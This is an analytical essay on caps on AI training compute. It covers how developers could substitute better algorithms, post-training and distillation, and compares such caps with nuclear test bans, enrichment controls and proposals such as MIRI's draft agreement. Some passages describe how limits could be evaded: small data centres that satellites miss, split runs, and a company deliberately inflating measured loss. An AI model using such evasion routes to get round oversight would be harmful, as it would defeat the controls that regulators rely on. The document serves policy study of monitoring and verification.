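The figure of two to three days comes from comparing two runs of a forecasting model. The postponed training run has not begun, the dangerous capabilities have not arrived, and nobody will ever see what would have happened if Anthropic had started in November.

That model's dates are very sensitive to its assumptions. The version by ronbodkin separates judgement about which small experiments will hold up at full scale from judgement about which goals matter in real use. If both improve at the original rate, AI that can outperform top experts arrives in June 2027. If judgement about goals improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029. A comparison between two runs of the model may be more reliable than either date, because an error in both partly cancels out. But if researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas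 work at full scale, waiting for one slows progress more than the AI Futures Project estimates.

Other observers have disagreed about whether the delay changes anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and would spend the time and chips on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company's steps, mainly its 14-day wait before using new models for research, to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving in fog near a cliff. However, the transfer of more than 100 staff should also slow capabilities research, and the estimate for the postponed run does not include that effect.

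Even a perfect estimate of the effects of a six-week delay would be weak evidence about a lasting cap. Anthropic expects to start the run in January, so it has good reason to keep its chips, staff and plans in place, and it will soon be able to test at full scale what its researchers find in the meantime. A company under a permanent cap could do none of this. Its shortfall would also keep growing, unlike that of a company whose run is only delayed. If the largest runs elsewhere grew fivefold each year, a capped developer would be behind by a factor of 5 after one year and 25 after two.

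A long cap would also give developers more time and more reason to find substitutes, since few companies would reorganise their research over a six-week cap but most would over a five-year one. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a limit on how low a model's pre-training loss may fall. They thought it plausible that existing models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build more capable systems despite the limit. If so, a cap on pre-training would come too late to prevent such a researcher from being built, however long the cap lasted.

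They also warned that developers would keep discovering better methods they were not allowed to use in a large run. If a government then lifted the limit, or a company broke it, the accumulated improvements could very quickly bring capabilities back close to the original trend. Anthropic's delay will end this way on a small scale when the January run uses six weeks of new methods.

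## Where does the comparison between tests and training runs fail?

Anthropic's January run should produce a new model, whereas a nuclear test produced only measurements for its designers. A laboratory that obeyed the test ban kept every warhead it had, but a developer that obeys a training cap goes without the model the run would have produced. In this respect, limits on AI training are less likely to push development into substitutes.

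Under a test ban, a weapons designer cannot find out whether a simulation was right, because that would take a test. A developer who trains a small model with a better method can try it the same day and correct any mistakes, so AI substitutes can improve by trial and error. This advantage probably matters more than the loss of large training runs when developers pursue abilities that large models have already shown, because they know what to aim for. The loss probably matters more for abilities that no model has shown.

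### Is a training run more like enriching uranium?

If a training run makes the product, the production of fissile material may be a closer nuclear parallel than a test. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this comparison. Mills turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant, with data as the material being processed.

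Uranium enrichment and AI training are both expensive and difficult, and their products can be useful or dangerous. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can make bomb material if they run for longer in a different arrangement, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a harmful one. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company.

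The parallel with uranium enrichment also helps explain why further training of an existing model is such an effective substitute. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons, so a state with a stock of reactor fuel has a long head start. A developer with a large model trained before a cap has a similar head start, as OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3 showed. But because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, they are harder to control than fuel, which inspectors can weigh and seal.

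Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards can't detect them as they can nuclear material. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Weapon designs alone have rarely been enough for a state to build a bomb, but someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training.

The most important difference for displacement is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, while the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls at least threefold a year on most estimates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has for decades used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon. Skilled designers can manage with less, but physics limits how much less. If the uranium requirement also fell threefold a year, 25 kilograms would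 shrink to about 100 grams in five years, and inspectors would have to account for amounts that small.

Controls on fissile material have also caused displacement. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that could have produced plutonium, and Iraq then worked secretly on enriching uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq nearly succeeded despite inspections, which at the time concentrated on sites that states had declared. But Iraq had only two materials to choose from, both of which required large plants, whereas AI developers find new ways to save computation every year. So although a training run is closer to enrichment than to testing in what it produces, displacement is more likely in AI than in either.

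### What the substitutes achieve and who can copy them

Stewardship mostly preserved confidence in old weapons, whereas a better training method can produce a model more capable than any earlier one of the same size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expected better methods to keep improving AI under their proposed cap, so their draft treaty restricts some research as well as training.

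The reward for improvement also differs. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. A nuclear power could therefore be fairly content with the arsenal it had in 1996, but an AI company that stops improving its models loses customers to better ones, so it has a stronger reason to find substitutes.

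Nuclear simulation also spread slowly. The United States needed decades and billions of dollars a year to build its programme, and another state with the same computers would still have lacked the test data. A developer with suitable chips can use a published algorithm on the day it appears, although some methods deliver their full benefit only in runs that a cap would forbid. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has paid for the original innovation.

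Because methods are easy to copy, a training cap would not benefit the leaders as the test ban did. The ban favoured the states with the most test data, but a cap would hold the leaders back while others used shared methods to catch up. The leaders would therefore have less reason to accept a cap than the United States had to accept the test ban.

### What outsiders can see

The CTBT's monitoring stations are built to detect the waves that a nuclear explosion sends through the ground and air, and the radioactive particles it can release. A training run has no such signature, but the data centre that houses it needs power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how small a data centre could be before satellites were likely to miss it. The last column below assumes each chip works at the speed DeepSeek and Meta achieved.

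| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3.4 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 34 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 11 months |

A computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in one sample and missed all four smaller ones. A developer could therefore exceed the proposed 10^24 limit in about five weeks in a building that satellites would probably overlook. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before, so the same computation needs less power each year. The 10-megawatt figure comes from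 a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, particularly if they also track chips from the factory.

A training run often lasts weeks, which gives inspectors time to stop it, whereas a nuclear test is over before anyone can respond.

Small experiments are much harder to observe than large training runs, since they can share a data centre with ordinary commercial work. A government could confirm that a company had stopped its largest runs without learning how quickly its researchers were improving their methods. This mainly makes displacement harder to measure, but it could also make displacement more likely, because officials will be slow to restrict a substitute they cannot see.

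AI experiments use the same kind of chips as the banned training runs, so records of chip use could in principle cover both. Nuclear inspectors had no comparable records of simulations. If governments tracked chip use, the shift into substitutes could become easier to limit in AI than it was under the test ban.

### State laboratories and companies

After the Cold War, the American weapons laboratories' main customer was the same government that had stopped the tests. It wanted few new warheads and paid the laboratories to develop substitutes for testing. The shift to substitutes was official policy, and Congress could have ended it by cutting the budget.

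AI developers have many customers, and a cap would not reduce the demand for better models. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). A company that found a way to build a better model under the cap could pay for the work from sales. Apart from the speed of algorithmic progress, this commercial demand is probably the strongest reason to expect more displacement in AI than under the test ban.

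Governments have more legal power over companies than over one another. They can inspect a company's records, fine it or close it, which should make secret violations rarer. But shifting development into substitutes is legal, so those powers don't prevent it.

### Training compute as a warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposes a more modest use for compute thresholds. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could continue developing AI without being taken by surprise.

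Daley thinks training compute is workable for this purpose because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power and coordination, which can produce evidence of the run before the model is finished. But compute is not "a permanent proxy" for capability. Reasoning models can gain new abilities from computation after training, and better algorithms can let a smaller run reach the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

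Daley distinguishes more efficient algorithms from two kinds of cheating. A secret data centre is a problem of detection, and a run split among several companies or countries is a problem of accounting. Better inspection helps with both kinds of cheating, but not with more efficient algorithms.

A warning system should cause less displacement than a cap. Declaring a run costs a developer some secrecy, but a cap prevents the run altogether, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to look for substitutes. The warning would still lose value as algorithms improved. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes a declared run today would need only a tenth of the computation after about two years. Developers could then reach it without declaring a run, and officials might wrongly conclude from the lack of declarations that developers were holding back.

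Monitoring could also fail for political reasons. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for the treaty that still allowed underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, because the records that reveal a forbidden training run could also reveal commercial and military secrets. Each side might restrict access for fear of spying, and politicians on the other side would then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

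Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history helps explain how states verify an agreement, but it doesn't show that they will want one. Some Cold War treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a country expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it has little reason to give its rivals early warning.

### Is the analogy worth keeping?

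In September 2026, commentators still disagreed about whether nuclear history was a useful guide for AI policy. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argued that people trying to verify limits on AI could learn from the long history of nuclear verification. Five days later, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

The best case for dropping the comparison is that it makes AI look easier to contain than it is. Nuclear controls work because a few suppliers can withhold an essential material. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no such input, since smugglers can move chips, rivals can learn to make them and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Controls also give people a reason to look for substitutes. Klyman and Piliero add that no clear line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because a model that helps chemists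 design medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent. They would prefer limits on how states use AI, like the rules the superpowers once agreed on for their warships at sea.

Hatz (2025), however, reviewed 43 studies in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts, examples of failure and a wider range of policies to consider. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Baker offers a more practical reason for keeping the analogy. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and all grew out of weaker ones, which suggests that an imperfect system for AI could be worth starting.

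Hatz's argument is convincing for a study of displacement. The nuclear record gives us reason to ask what a restricted activity was for and which substitutes serve the same purpose, and those questions apply equally well to AI. But how much substitutes made up for lost nuclear tests can't be used to predict how much they would make up for limits on AI training, because the nuclear result depended on old test data, weak demand for new weapons and the fixed physics of a bomb.

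The case for copying nuclear institutions depends more heavily on the technologies being alike. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) bases this case on the largest training runs being expensive, visible and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more computing power, and accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. The largest runs are still growing, which supports that assumption for the most capable models. But algorithms have already improved enough to weaken the case considerably for any fixed level of capability.

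## How could a limit on AI training take account of substitutes?

Governments extended naval limits to cruisers and missile limits to warheads only after the substitutes had appeared, and the EU is doing the same with imported steel goods. People drafting limits on AI can try to plan for substitutes before they appear. They could lower a training cap as methods improve, restrict the research that improves those methods, count all computing used for research, or test what finished models can do.

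### Lowering the threshold each year

The simplest way to account for better algorithms is to lower the cap on a schedule. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years to stop models with the same capability. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, the cap must fall to 10^19 FLOP, less than researchers used to develop the Transformer in 2017.

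The regulated activity stays easy to define, because officials still count the operations in a training run. Choosing the rate is harder because estimates range from 3 to 60, so somebody has to adjust the cap as new evidence arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives this job to an international technical body in its draft agreement, outlined in its *Summary*. The body would test new models in secret and use the results to update the thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from the United States and China. Lowering a threshold would make somebody's planned run illegal, so the body would face pressure not to do it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold in Europe.

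A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14–16 new models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would catch more every year. The relative threshold keeps the inspectors' workload manageable, so it suits a rule that selects models for inspection. It would be useless as a cap because it rises as runs grow.

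Even a falling cap doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. It also becomes harder to enforce. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors must watch smaller clusters as training needs less computation. If 16 chips is the right allowance today and the computation needed falls threefold each year, the allowance would shrink to one chip in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3–10 times the capacity of most home computers, so those would reach the limit one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research instead.

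### What the draft agreement would forbid

MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. The draft sets three limits on training.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
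| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24, for any training | Prohibited |

The middle limit covers the kind of substitute OpenAI used to get from GPT-4o to o3. Under the standard formula, a developer could train Llama 3.1-405B on about 41 billion more tokens before reaching the limit. Most distillation into small models would escape it, since DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter example took roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to require even a report.

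For a run that needs approval, the developer would submit its code and an estimate of the computation, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to agree, and officials could pause the run if the model's abilities alarmed them. An earlier version of the rule, *Article IV*, treats a run as approved if officials don't respond within 30 days. It would also let two-thirds of the governing council exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP. Exemptions reduce what society gives up, but officials would have to make sure that a large "medical" model was not also a general one.

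The precedents MIRI cites include the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which also set a numerical limit on the largest permitted test. These treaties are good precedents for setting a limit but poor ones for dealing with substitutes, such as simulation in place of nuclear tests and cruisers in place of battleships. For its research restrictions, MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its "born secret" doctrine, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

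### Restricting the research itself

The draft would restrict research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and how to make them. It would also restrict training methods for general-purpose AI that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". Officials could ban such work or review and monitor it. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Indonesia made a similar proposal in the test-ban talks, to outlaw simulation, but most delegations thought it went too far.

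An inspector can count operations but has to judge what "dramatically" means. A better way to filter data for a medical model may work just as well for a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a research-controls division staffed by the member states, so scientists would often have to ask whether a project was allowed.

Enforcement is the obvious objection, because inspectors could not find much of the forbidden research by tracking chips. In Barnett's earlier study, about half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, half the number anyone could keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues rely instead on tracking people, because they think only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods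 on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. That check should work well against a company that wants to use its discovery openly, but it would not catch a government that kept the discovery for a secret run.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that it is unavoidable here because AI capability comes from both computation and algorithms, and limiting only one leaves the other free to grow. A sudden advance in algorithms, unlike steady progress, might come without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

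They also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

The argument from necessity is stronger, because any cap meant to last many years would erode in the same way, whatever its purpose. The reply to the worry about authoritarianism persuades only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and close. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower would see little justification for a system of questioning scientists about their work.

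### Which losses could governments reverse?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a co-author of the draft, asked how governments might lose the ability to impose such a regime later. The paper lists 15 ways and classes five as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new approaches to AI, including inference scaling
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
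- the release of AI that can run and copy itself without human help

Barnett classes six others as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four, such as company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, and trained models are hard to recall because they are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A company that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any that could automate enough AI research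 to produce a dangerous successor.

Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research within months, but the timing depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a government caps training at a tenth of the computation that a dangerous model needs today. If that requirement falls 60-fold a year, the margin lasts about seven months, and if it falls threefold a year, just over two years, so Barnett's claim fits the high estimates of algorithmic progress better. Restrictions on human researchers would also lose much of their value once AI systems could do the research.

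The classification is Barnett's judgement, and the paper says nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so it recommends much milder measures than the draft agreement. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These measures don't limit training or research, so they give developers little reason to look for substitutes.

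### Capping all the computing used for research

Final training runs probably take only a tenth to a fifth of a leading developer's research computing. A cap on all research computing would also cover the rest, including small experiments, synthetic data and the AI systems that help with research. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of its computing that a company may use to make AI more capable.

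A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing. It raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 per cent and gives more to safety research and to filters against misuse. Its research would slow, but it could sell more of its existing service.

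Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for this over delaying training runs, because a delay would let better methods accumulate unused where rivals could steal them. Whitfill and colleagues' model offers some support for limiting experiments as well as training, because in the model slower growth in computing slows progress proportionally. That result would not hold if AI researchers could make progress without much more computing for experiments.

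Capabilities research is hard to define. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but admit that they have no crisp definition. To discourage mislabelling, companies would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as something else. Larsen and Dean think an audit with extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing, a company capped at 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent for capabilities research.

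Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid part of this problem. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving only 5 per cent for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. A company would have little reason to hide a valuable new training method in research that its competitors could read.

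A cap on research's share of computing also weakens as companies buy more chips. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing grew by 180 per cent a year, as in the AI Futures Project's model, then after about 17 months 15 per cent of it would equal today's 64 per cent. The cap would still slow the company relative to an uncapped rival, whose computing would also have grown, but it would not hold research at today's level. Larsen and Dean expect a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 to delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. They consider this insufficient and would use the year to negotiate something more lasting.

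### Making new models wait

The rule Amodei proposed in November targets AI systems that help build their successors. A developer would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to research future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

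Lifland estimated how much such waits, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
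| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They are still far longer than the two or three days that the AI Futures Project expects from Anthropic's postponed training run, because a waiting period applies to every new model. All the estimates in the table come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

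Developers improve models continuously, so a rule must define when a new model begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a waiting period start when a developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights. Until the period ended, staff could use that version only for safety tests. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete the waiting period. Developers could keep training the model during this period, because banning further training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused methods accumulate.

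A waiting period doesn't restrict human research or the size of training runs. A company could also do its research with a competitor's new public model, or on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland therefore thinks auditors would need a full account of a company's computing to enforce this rule too.

Lifland and colleagues have suggested a much longer wait of about nine months. In late November, elifland and romeo (2026) argued in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps on research computing are about as good as such waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run.

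### Limits based on tested capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that reaches a certain level of ability. In principle it would cover every substitute, because it would apply whether the ability came from a large run, better data or longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives reasons to prefer such a rule to counting operations. Reasoning training often adds more capability per operation than other kinds of training after the main run, and tools such as web search can improve a model without any training.

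OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A more efficient algorithm would not get them around the limit, because it would apply to the loss however little computation they used to reach it. They could still improve models through training after pre-training.

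Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its average loss per token is 0.6 when the word is split into two tokens and 0.4 when it is split into three. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but Larsen and colleagues describe a harder one, which is that a company could deliberately raise a very capable model's measured loss. For example, if the company trained the model never to write the letter Z, its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

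Somebody must train a model before anyone can test what it can do, so if it turns out to be dangerous, the developer already has it. Current tests also miss important abilities. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing needs a limit on something it can measure beforehand, such as computation.

These weaknesses are a reason to use the two measures for different jobs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that may be risky and deserve closer examination. The EU's threshold works roughly this way. Like a duty to declare large runs, it gives developers much less reason to look for a way around it than a ban would. An efficient small model could still escape examination, so officials would also have to look at some models below the threshold.

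Somebody would then have to decide what result is bad enough to stop a model. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is so weak, and would rather cap research computing for now. As an example of a standard, Lifland and colleagues gave a limit of 1 per cent a month on a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. A company exactly at that limit would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing one over a year. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a company had stayed within the limit.

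### The case against any cap

Amodei supports slowing AI down but rejects a halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls a pause a likely blunder, because a country might have to resume development later from a worse position. He is more open to controlling the speed of progress, but complains that nobody has worked out what that would mean in practice.

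How much a country loses by pausing AI training depends on who else pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is why they want a global agreement. Parrack thinks the United States can tolerate a slowdown anyway, because its main advantage is having nine times as much computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage would survive a cap on training, but only while export controls kept working.

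A cap could also cause a burst of progress when it ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if the limit disappears suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been. They could catch up after a training cap by using the methods they had accumulated, or after a cap on research computing by switching chips back to research. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay may still be worthwhile, and that a government could lift a limit gradually.

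The history of substitutes gives opponents another argument. A narrow cap on training runs is fairly cheap to enforce, but algorithmic progress would probably undo it within a few years. A cap that dealt with this progress would require auditors inside companies and perhaps official permission for some research. Anyone who finds those powers unacceptable has good reason to oppose the narrow cap too, because governments would be under pressure to widen it once it began to fail.
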